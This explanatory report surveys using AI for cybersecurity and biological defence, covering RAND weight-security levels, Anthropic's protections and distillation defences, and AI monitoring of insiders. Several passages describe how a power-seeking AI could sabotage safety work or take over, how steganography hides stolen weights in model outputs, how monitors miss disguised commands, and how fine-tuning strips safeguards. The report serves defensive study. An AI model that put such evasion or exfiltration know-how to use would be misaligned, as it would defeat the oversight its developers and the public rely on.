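# Using advanced AI for cybersecurity and biological defence rather than alignment

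## What it means to use AI for defence instead of alignment

Most work on making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe deals with how to train, test and supervise the AI itself. Proponents of a different approach want to use part of the labour of capable AI systems to protect computers against intrusion and people against disease, so that an attack fails even if a person or an AI attempts it. The two applications that recur in this literature are guarding AI models against theft and detecting or limiting the use of AI for large-scale biological attacks.

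### Basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, such as generating text, images or audio. A developer builds such a model by adjusting a very large quantity of numbers until the model's outputs improve. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the open release of models, similarly describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned. Weights are stored as computer files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers, where customers can send requests to the model without getting access to the files. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights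 for anyone to download.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm. Solving one problem may not solve the other, since a system that faithfully carries out its user's intentions will also carry out bad ones unless something prevents it. Bengio and colleagues classify cyberattacks and biological weapons under "malicious use", and the loss of human control over AI under "malfunctions". They also report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies thought this was enough reason to act, although it is weaker than a finding that the models would give such help.

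### The proposal

Defence needs skilled people to check code for flaws, review network logs, and work out whether an unusual cluster of infections is the start of an epidemic, and such people are scarce. If AI systems can do this work cheaply and in large quantities, defences that were too laborious become practical. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, advise planners to prepare for "abundant cognition" of this kind. One of their examples is a contact-tracing app that gives each user individual advice based on detailed information about their exposure to infection, which no public health service could afford to do by hand.

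The defences in question are supposed to work regardless of who attacks. Once a company has repaired a flaw in its software, the flaw is closed to a criminal, a foreign intelligence service and a misbehaving AI alike. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gives a biological example with numbers. The occasion was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, supposes that better indoor air cuts the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, that people who learn of their infection at once and isolate cut it by a further factor of 3, and that a modest boost to the immune system contributes a factor of 1.5. Together:

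4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A disease's basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies down when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. An 18-fold reduction would lower an R0 of 15 to 15/18, or about 0.83, and Buterin concludes that even measles could no longer spread.

The factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure keeps its full effect when the others are already in place and that nearly everyone adopts all of them. Buterin concedes that deployment on a short timeline looks unrealistic today, but he argues that AI could do the work under the scenario's own assumptions. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. More important here, the calculation does not depend on who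 released the pathogen, or why. Buterin also argues that the defence does not have to be complete, because a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail would deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

### Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety"

*AI for AI safety* (March 2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out how this kind of defence relates to alignment research. In his account, a civilisation needs three "security factors" to reach superintelligence safely: the ability to make each new level of AI capability safe, to judge how dangerous a given development is, and to hold development back when necessary. He uses "AI for AI safety" to mean any strategy that relies centrally on future AI labour to strengthen these factors, without assuming that human researchers must first make radical progress on alignment.

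Carlsmith compares the most capable AI that a developer has built (the "capability frontier") with the most capable AI that the developer could handle safely (the "safety range"). The developer risks losing control once the frontier passes the range. Both can grow through feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do AI research that produces better systems, which do further research faster, so the frontier may advance very quickly. In the safety loop, developers use the systems they can already handle safely to strengthen the security factors, which lets them safely use more capable systems for the same work. The strategy succeeds if the safety loop outpaces the capabilities loop or restrains it. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that the more a developer relies on restraint, the less new capability becomes available to the safety loop, so that loop stalls too.

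The most prominent candidate for the safety loop is automated alignment research, in which AI systems propose ideas, criticise them, run experiments and interpret the results. Carlsmith also includes "hardening the broader world". AI systems could write and check more secure software, watch for AI systems operating without authorisation, detect attempts to manipulate people, and help develop cheap diagnostic tests, disease surveillance, protective equipment and vaccines. Economic competition from ordinary AI systems would also make it harder for a rogue AI to amass money and influence, although he doubts that safety efforts should concentrate there. He counts oversight and monitoring of an AI inside the company that runs it as alignment research, along with work on its motivations, so hardening covers only protection of the wider world.

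He thinks hardening has a downside too. Some proposals for preventing a reckless race to superintelligence depend on rival powers being able to sabotage each other's AI projects with cyberattacks, and much better cybersecurity would take that option away.

In the essay, Carlsmith says AI development is in the "sweet spot" when frontier systems are capable enough to radically improve the security factors, if people can get them to do so, but have no option of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures against them. Suppose that governments and companies can hold development back only for a limited time. If they pause before the sweet spot, they won't have much AI labour to use during the pause, and if they pause after it, they will be working alongside systems that could already take over. Pausing in the sweet spot lets them use each month for AI-driven safety work.

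The upper edge of the sweet spot depends on countermeasures as well as on AI capability. An AI that could seize control of a world with poor computer security and slow vaccine development might be unable to do so in a better-protected one. Carlsmith notes that AI labour can help to widen the sweet spot by improving such protections, but he doubts that countermeasures alone could contain superintelligent agents. Beyond the sweet spot is what he calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on their choosing not to. He expects that control over AI systems' motivations will have to play at least some part there, which helps to explain why he ranks automated alignment research as the most important application of AI for AI safety, ahead of hardening. In the next essay in the series, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he is most optimistic about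 alignment research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods.

The sweet spot may not exist. AI systems might become able to take over before, or just as, they become useful enough to help. Developers might also pass through the sweet spot too fast for it to matter, or fail to get the useful work out of the systems. Carlsmith sees three deeper objections behind these worries: that people cannot judge the AI's safety work well enough, that a power-seeking AI would sabotage that work in particular, and that any AI able to help would also be able to take over. He does not measure where the sweet spot begins or ends, so readers cannot tell from the essay whether today's systems are in it. He also admits that a plan to race towards the brink and brake at the last moment "justifiably" invites scepticism.

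In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that its categories describe the debate about AI safety better than they describe future AI systems. He also objected that the safety range applies to a single developer, whereas humanity's survival depends on what every developer can and cannot handle. Carlsmith replied that an earlier essay in the series acknowledges multiple actors, and that he chose the simpler picture deliberately. Wentworth's second objection arguably strengthens the case for hardening, because a repaired software flaw or a faster vaccine protects against both a company's own models and a careless competitor's, while aligning the company's own models does nothing about the competitor's.

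### Defensive acceleration and Forethought's list of tools

Carlsmith describes his idea as closely related to Buterin's "d/acc", which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin proposed it in November 2023 in an essay, "My techno-optimism", which answered a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, and to choose those that do not give more power to a central authority. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants safety that does not assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He asks how an AI would take over the world and matches a field of defence to each answer: computer security if it hacks, biological defence if it creates a plague, and protection of public information if it persuades people. The criticism he found most compelling came from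 AI safety researchers, who replied that superintelligence may be only a few years away and that nobody can build all these defences in time. In response, he proposed stopgaps, including legal liability that extends to the owners of equipment an AI takes over, and a mechanism in industrial AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. His programme is broader than Carlsmith's, since it covers pandemics and authoritarian government as threats in their own right and does not depend on AI doing the work. AI has nevertheless become more central to it. Inabinet (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, reports that he expects AI-assisted formal verification (machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification) to become one of the most important tools in computer security.

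Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt published their paper through Forethought, a research organisation, in the same month as Carlsmith's essay. Carlsmith commented on their drafts, so the two texts are not independent support for the same idea. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss AI tools that could reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They sort these into tools that improve foresight and judgement (e.g. forecasting systems), tools that help groups to cooperate (e.g. automated negotiation or treaty verification), and tools that address a specific risk. The last group consists of automated research into AI safety, much better information security, and monitoring for pandemic pathogens. Market demand will produce many such tools eventually, but they think that deliberate effort could bring some forward by weeks or months, and neglected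 ones perhaps by years. The world would be safer if, for example, a tool that detects orders for dangerous DNA arrived before AI could help a novice to design such DNA, and a small gain in time might change which comes first. To gain that time, they suggest assembling training data, building ways to grade performance, persuading companies to set aside computing power, and removing obstacles to adoption. Most of this needs nobody else's agreement, unlike an attempt to delay a dangerous capability. They recommend that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk make such tools their focus now. That figure and the estimates of time gained are judgements rather than calculations.

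None of these writers proposes giving up alignment research. Carlsmith ranks it first, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include automating it among their tools, and Buterin calls it "still good". The choice between defence and alignment is thus about where to direct additional AI labour. The further claim that defence could replace alignment altogether is much more contested.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt differ from Buterin on the spread of AI models. They value information security partly because it could limit the spread of powerful models, which might make it easier for developers to agree not to race. Buterin thinks that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and that some diffusion of technology is necessary to keep a balance of power. Someone who agrees with him could support every measure to secure hospitals and power grids and still hesitate to restrict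 the strongest models to a few companies. Moulange raises a more practical problem in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. Using chemical and biological defence as his example, he argues that besides choosing the right technology and developing it early, somebody must plan in advance how defenders will get it, and then carry out the plan.

### Why weight theft and biological misuse belong together

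A developer that keeps its weights private can guard against biological misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns, and running a blocking classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and stops those it judges dangerous. The refusals come from the model's weights, while the classifier and the monitoring run separately on the developer's servers. A thief who copies the weights can therefore run the model without the classifier or the monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing.

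Experience with open-weight models suggests that a developer would keep little control over a model whose weights were stolen. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers who release weights can no longer observe or trace how people use the model, and malicious actors can remove its safety features by fine-tuning, i.e. training it further on material of their choice. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. Both documents concern weights that developers published on purpose, but a stolen copy behaves in the same way. Theft could even be worse than open release, because a developer that expects to keep its weights private has less reason than one planning to publish them to filter harmful topics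 out of the training data or to test what the model does after malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such testing as necessary for open models.

Safeguards on a developer's servers therefore depend on the weights staying there. But running and modifying the largest models takes hardware and expertise, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* attributes the risk from frontier open-weight models mainly to well-resourced actors. A state that stole a model might keep it for its own use, and the danger from small groups would grow mainly if the copy then leaked further.

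Secrecy also protects a given level of ability only for a time. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the lag of open-weight models behind leading closed ones at less than a year and shrinking, and in August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put it at several months. Weight security can keep dangerous biological help out of reach only until a freely available model can provide it, though it continues to protect any abilities that only the strongest models have. Defences that work outside the AI company, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA or the early detection of outbreaks, do not depend on weight security.

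### Three aims that need separate treatment

Discussions of defensive AI often move between stopping thieves, stopping people who misuse AI, and limiting an AI that acts against its developers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, for instance, say that information security limits the spread of models and, in the next sentence, that it makes it harder for a rogue model to copy itself out of its developer's control. A single measure may well do both, but these adversaries have different kinds of access, so a defence that works against one may be useless against another.

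A model's behaviour has no bearing on whether someone can steal its weights, even if the model is perfectly aligned. That depends on how much skill and money an attacker needs to get the weights out, which the research organisation RAND grades on a scale from SL1 (protection against amateurs) to SL5 (protection against the top operations of the most capable states). Some thieves will be insiders, meaning people with legitimate access to a company's systems or attackers who have taken over such a person's account.

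Someone with a paid account may be able to misuse a model without stealing its weights, so even perfect protection of the weights would not stop them. Stopping them requires distinguishing dangerous requests from ordinary work in biology and medicine, which is difficult because many legitimate questions in these fields look alarming out of context. Each harmless request that a detector flags as dangerous takes up a researcher's time and gives the developer a reason to loosen the detector.

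An AI that acts against its developers starts inside the company's defences. It runs on the company's machines and may write the company's software or check it for flaws. A cap on how much data can leave the servers would hinder it much as it hinders a human thief, because the model's weights are large. But if human testers fail to break into a company from outside, that is evidence about thieves, and we learn little from it about an AI that already has access. Similarly, a trial in which an AI finds many software flaws shows that it can find them, but may not test whether it would report a flaw it could use itself.

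## How model weights can be stolen and how well they are protected

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. The report describes what an AI company would have to do to keep attackers of different strengths from copying its weights, and security reviewers still use its levels to grade companies.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because of what a thief gains by stealing them. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes computing power, data and research. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the finished weights can skip all of that, but still needs hardware to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief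 also needs the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of an AI company's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, whereas the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Most uses of a model do not require unrestricted access to the weights, so a company can keep them behind an interface that returns answers and resists copying. But the company cannot disconnect the machines that hold the weights, because customers expect to reach the model online at any time.

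### RAND's attackers and security levels

Nevo and colleagues identified 38 attack vectors, i.e. ways in which someone might get at the weights. They grouped them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- non-trivial access to data or networks
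- unauthorised physical access to the machines
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribing, deceiving or pressuring staff

RAND included an attack vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public. RAND also counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

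The report divides attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and each security level corresponds to one class. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise the levels roughly as follows:

| Level | What the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
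| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very strongest of these institutions |

The "institutions" in RAND's definitions of SL4 and SL5 are chiefly the hacking units of states. Even at SL5, a company could only "plausibly" claim to stop most of their operations. RAND also treats the five levels as thresholds on a continuum, so a company just below SL3 may differ little from one just above it.

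The framework's scores are based on expert judgement. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They asked how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker, showed the experts the provisional scores, and held workshops where the experts could debate them. The published scores are rough averages of these judgements and don't measure how often an attack succeeds. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought wrong, so some scores will have had much less scrutiny than others.

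### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper called their systems highly vulnerable to state hackers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Two days before the story came out, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies threaten widely used encryption, which gives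 foreign states another reason to hack the two companies.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the rating's precision. Outside reviewers can't see how a company has set up its networks or whether staff follow access rules, so they could have rated Anthropic too low or too high.

Anthropic agrees with its critics on the main question, though. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own report, reports that Anthropic designed its current protections for weights against cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that use novel chains of zero-days. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and each flaw in a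 chain takes the attacker one step further into the system. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so excluding sophisticated ones could by itself put a company slightly below that level, though RAND and Anthropic may not mean quite the same people by "insiders". A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3.

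These ratings are hard to reconcile with what the companies have promised. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares developers' published safety policies. In each policy, the developer commits to protecting its weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as its models become more dangerous, and sets conditions for halting development if its protections are inadequate. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks, and that they should "be required to do a lot more".

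*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information to reach higher security levels. These measures would cost money and could also slow down the development of new models. A company that adopted them alone would risk falling behind competitors that did not, which may be why Rosen and Neuberger both want help from the government. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies.

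Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from several providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try, and it thinks AI capabilities are improving faster than defences. Outsiders have also begun to use AI against AI companies. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that people in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's model to get into OpenAI's product.

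In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and the contractors never had access to the weights. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access path had been open for several weeks by then, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic could end the contractors' use of the model by closing the path, but it could not have recovered the weights if they had been copied.

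Two of Anthropic's later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have the same weights. Fable 5 is on general release with broader blocking classifiers, while customers can use Mythos 5 only by invitation. Someone who stole the Fable 5 weights would not take the classifiers, and so would have Mythos 5 as well.

### Controls that need no AI

Anthropic lists ten controls on access to its weights. They are conventional computer security measures, and a company could use all of them without a capable AI model.

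Several security controls make a stolen identity less useful. Staff log in with hardware security keys, small physical devices, so a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password still cannot get in. Device authorisation restricts access to approved computers. Privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour, which limits how long an intruder can use a hijacked session. Network source policies reject powerful commands from unapproved locations.

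Two-party approval requires a second person's consent before anyone can access the weights. It is the most direct protection against a single dishonest employee. It fails if two employees conspire, if an attacker takes over both accounts, or if the second person approves requests without reading them. AI review of staff actions might reduce that last risk.

Other controls restrict what an intruder can do once inside. Binary allowlisting lets only approved programs run, so the intruder cannot simply install a copying tool. Network segmentation divides the company's systems into separate zones, so that breaking into an office computer does not give access to the servers with the weights. Restrictions on cloud storage locations stop anyone from moving the weights to their own account. Central monitoring collects records of activity and raises an alarm when it is unusual. The tenth control, an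 outbound data limit, caps how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights.

The controls are meant to work together, so an intruder with an employee's password would still need that employee's key, an approved computer, a colleague's consent and a way to get the file out. A zero-day may let an attacker skip some of these steps by exploiting a flaw in the software that enforces them. An attacker with a chain of several zero-days might skip most of the steps, which helps explain why Anthropic does not claim to stop states that have such chains.

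Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the controls work in practice. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but removed the caveats from the public version and did not identify the six controls. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether two-party approval applies to every copy of the weights.

### How long an outbound limit delays a thief

Suppose that the weights take up 2 terabytes, which is 2 million megabytes, and that the company lets no more than 1 megabyte a second leave the servers. Then copying them out takes:

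2,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

The limit gives the company's security staff about three weeks to notice the theft and stop it, though compressing the weights before sending them would shorten this. Its value therefore depends on how good their monitoring is. It also has to apply to the servers' combined traffic. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who takes control of 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each, which could be over before anyone reacts. A network limit also doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

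A more awkward problem is that AI companies make their money by sending data out. They can tightly limit every other route, but they have to let answers reach their customers. One megabyte a second is about 86 gigabytes a day, while Rinberg and colleagues put the traffic in and out of AI providers' data centres at often hundreds of gigabytes a day. If a company had to allow 1,000 gigabytes of answers out each day, and a thief could use all of that traffic, the thief could take 2 terabytes in two days.

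### Checking that the answers come from the model

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to guard that last route. They assume an attacker has taken control of an inference server, a machine that runs the model and sends out its answers, and is hiding pieces of the weights in those answers. A simple filter would catch the crudest method, which is to send the weights as long rows of numbers. A more careful attacker would use steganography, which hides information in innocent-looking material. Wherever several words would fit equally well in a sentence, the choice between them can encode a small piece of the weights. The text still reads normally, so a filter that looks for odd text may miss it.

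Their defence relies on how language models generate text, one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to choose among them. Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.6, "large" 0.3 and "huge" 0.1. In one common method, the server lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, so "big" covers 0 to 0.6, "large" covers 0.6 to 0.9, and "huge" covers the rest. If the random number is 0.72, the server must choose "large".

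A program calculates the random numbers from a starting value, the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can calculate them again. A second server that has the model, the customer's request and the seed can therefore work out which token the first server should have chosen. If the number was 0.72 and the answer contains "big", either the first server has a fault or someone has tampered with it. A reader would not notice, because all three words would look natural.

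In practice, honest servers do not always choose the same token, because of small rounding differences in their calculations. If the random number is 0.5999, one honest server may choose "big" and another "large". Rinberg and colleagues measured this variation and used it to estimate how likely an honest server would be to produce each token. The verifier flags tokens that are too unlikely. To stay hidden, an attacker can use only the choices on which honest servers might differ, and the researchers prove upper bounds on how much information those choices can carry.

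Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it. The verifier already has the whole text, so it can process the tokens in parallel, typically with three to ten times the throughput of generating them one at a time. Cryptographic proofs that a server ran the right model would offer stronger guarantees, but for models the size of Meta's Llama 2 (2023), they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

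The researchers tested their method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's information capacity without being detected, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. That delay might make the theft pointless, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones so closely that a comparable model might be free to download by then. A thief who wanted that particular model, for instance to look for weaknesses in it, would have less reason to give up.

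The false alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower. If the verifier checked a million honest outputs, the higher figure would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the lower one about 100. For a service with millions of users, that difference could determine whether staff can investigate every alarm. Some of the investigations would be useful even if no one were stealing weights, since the check also finds ordinary server bugs.

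The method works only if the attacker can neither control the verifier nor pick the seeds. Rinberg and colleagues therefore place the verifier on separate, isolated hardware and software. The verifier needs its own copy of the model, which the company must also protect. An attacker who could pick the seeds could use them to choose among words. The check covers only the answers sent to customers, so a thief could still go after backups or the computers of the engineers who develop the model.

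The researchers also exclude cases in which the model's own intended behaviour reveals the weights. The verifier compares the answer with what the model would have written, so a model that hid information in its own answers would pass. The method is therefore a much weaker defence against a misaligned AI than against people who have broken into a server. Within those limits, the researchers present it as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5. Their models were much smaller than the frontier models that most need protecting, and each company would have to measure how much honest servers vary when they run frontier models.

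### Research insights

A competitor who learns how a company trains its models may be able to build a similar one without stealing any weights. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), addresses this risk and defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. It cites a finding that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained 16 months' worth of improvements would need only a quarter as much computing power to reach the same performance.

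Insights are much harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a single conversation may be enough to pass one on. Limits on outbound data don't protect a secret short enough to fit in a paragraph. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

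Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors and define five insight security levels, which match the same five classes of attacker. The experts they consulted thought that even for the weakest class, it would be highly feasible to recruit or deceive people and to exploit weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures. Some of the most serious leaks might happen without an attacker, for example when an employee reveals too much at a conference or a party.

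Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information, staff and computer systems so that few people know the whole of anything important. They think companies can probably start on the first three levels today, with measures such as formal classification of data and programmes to detect insider threats. The top two levels would change how a company works, and could require shielded and isolated workplaces, government-standard vetting of staff, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help. Research also depends on people discussing half-finished ideas with colleagues, so the measures that best protect insights are likely to slow it down.

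A company might reasonably protect its weights and its training insights to different levels. But it cannot neglect the weights, because studying them can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Weights arguably matter more for preventing misuse, because a small group that steals them needs only enough hardware to run the model, while a stolen training method is of little use to anyone who cannot afford to train a large model.

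### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions or tasks to another company's stronger model and trains its own weaker model to respond in the same way. The developer needs a reasonable model to start from, and the result is not a copy of the original. However, the developer's model can gain abilities that the other company spent a great deal to develop, and it may lack that company's safeguards.

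Anthropic treats distillation as a form of attack. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop lists distillation among the report's seven areas of harm, alongside biological misuse and cyber operations. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms, which are its competitors, of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities.

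Protecting the weights does not prevent distillation, because the attacker trains another model on the original model's answers and doesn't need its weights. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model improves noticeably at agentic tasks (ones that take many steps) in coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript were 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them would total 1 gigabyte, which could be sent in about 17 minutes under a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Rinberg and colleagues' method would not detect the attack either, since the model really does produce every answer.

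The defences have to make a model's answers less useful for training other models while keeping them useful to customers. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5, it also began using a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to replace passages of 50 to 500 tokens that the model writes between actions when it uses software tools with shorter paraphrases. The original passages could teach another model how to plan.

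To test these measures, Anthropic trained base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) on transcripts from its live service. With the defences in place, the models learned clearly less about agentic coding and hacking. The results for biology were mixed, so the measures offer less assurance against biological misuse. Anthropic describes the measures as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get round them.

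Anthropic expects that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation will make stealing a model's weights more attractive, because it will be harder to obtain the model's abilities in other ways.

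## AI that watches and limits what insiders can do

Two-party approval and central monitoring depend on people checking carefully, and their time is limited. A company could check everything its employees do on sensitive machines, but it might need almost as many checkers as engineers. Redwood Research's June 2024 essay *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, by Buck Shlegeris, is the first full statement of the idea that AI could do this checking.

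Shlegeris considers policies that would make a company safer but don't work with human labour alone, because they take too much of it or give too much power to the people who carry them out. He sets aside the better-known use of AI to find and repair software flaws. He concentrates on insiders because most outside attackers start by getting the means to impersonate one. He assumes that the AI is not itself trying to defeat the security measures; a company would have to establish that separately. On that assumption, he thinks powerful AI could drastically reduce the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data, but he is "very unsure" whether it would radically reduce computer security risk overall.

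### Reviewing every action

The most direct of his four mechanisms is monitoring. When an employee types a command on a company computer, an AI reviews the command and its context before it runs. If the command looks very suspicious, the AI blocks it and alerts another employee to review it. If it looks only somewhat suspicious, the AI lets it run but flags it for later review without telling the user. Two-party approval is practical only for a few important actions, whereas an AI could review all of them.

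Monitoring fails if an insider can write a command whose harmful effect the AI does not recognise. It could also slow people down. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that existing language-model systems take 3 to 5 seconds per alert. If every command took that long to check, an engineer who typed 200 commands a day would spend 10 to 17 minutes waiting. A company might therefore check only the commands that could do serious damage before they run, and review the rest afterwards.

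The larger difficulty is false alarms. Suppose that people and programs at a company run a million commands a day, that one of these is malicious, and that the AI wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones:

999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Even if the AI never misses a malicious command, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs of AI in security work, assumes that analysts spend 10 minutes on a low-severity alert and an hour on a high-severity one. At 10 minutes each, 1,000 alarms would take about 167 hours, a day's work for 21 people. They would almost always find nothing wrong, and would probably soon stop reading carefully.

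A second AI could investigate the alarms before anyone sees them. If it dismisses 99 per cent of 1,000 false alarms, ten are left, and a small team can spend an hour on each. But it may also dismiss a real one. If the first AI flags 90 per cent of malicious commands and the second passes on 90 per cent of those, people see 81 per cent of malicious commands (0.9 × 0.9).

A disguise that hides one command from the AI may well hide an insider's other commands too. This could make a theft that needs five commands much more likely to succeed than if the AI's mistakes were independent. In that case, if each command had a 19 per cent chance of escaping notice, all five would escape about once in 4,000 attempts. The second AI also adds less if it has only the same information as the first, so it needs other evidence, such as whether the employee's team had planned the work.

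The system can be useful without being perfect. Shlegeris points out that spies have trouble practising against a company's defences, because the company can dismiss them after one failed attempt, before they find a method that works.

### Doing the sensitive task for people

Shlegeris's second mechanism, "trust displacement", takes away employees' power to do damage, whereas monitoring tries to catch them using it. Suppose an engineer has to free up space on a server that holds model weights. Someone who can delete and move files there can probably copy them too. Under trust displacement, the engineer describes the task in English, and an AI administrator chooses and runs the commands. The engineer still decides what needs doing and checks the result, but can no longer run commands on that server. To do damage, the engineer would have to describe an innocent-sounding task that leads the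 AI to write a harmful command, which Shlegeris hopes is harder than writing one directly.

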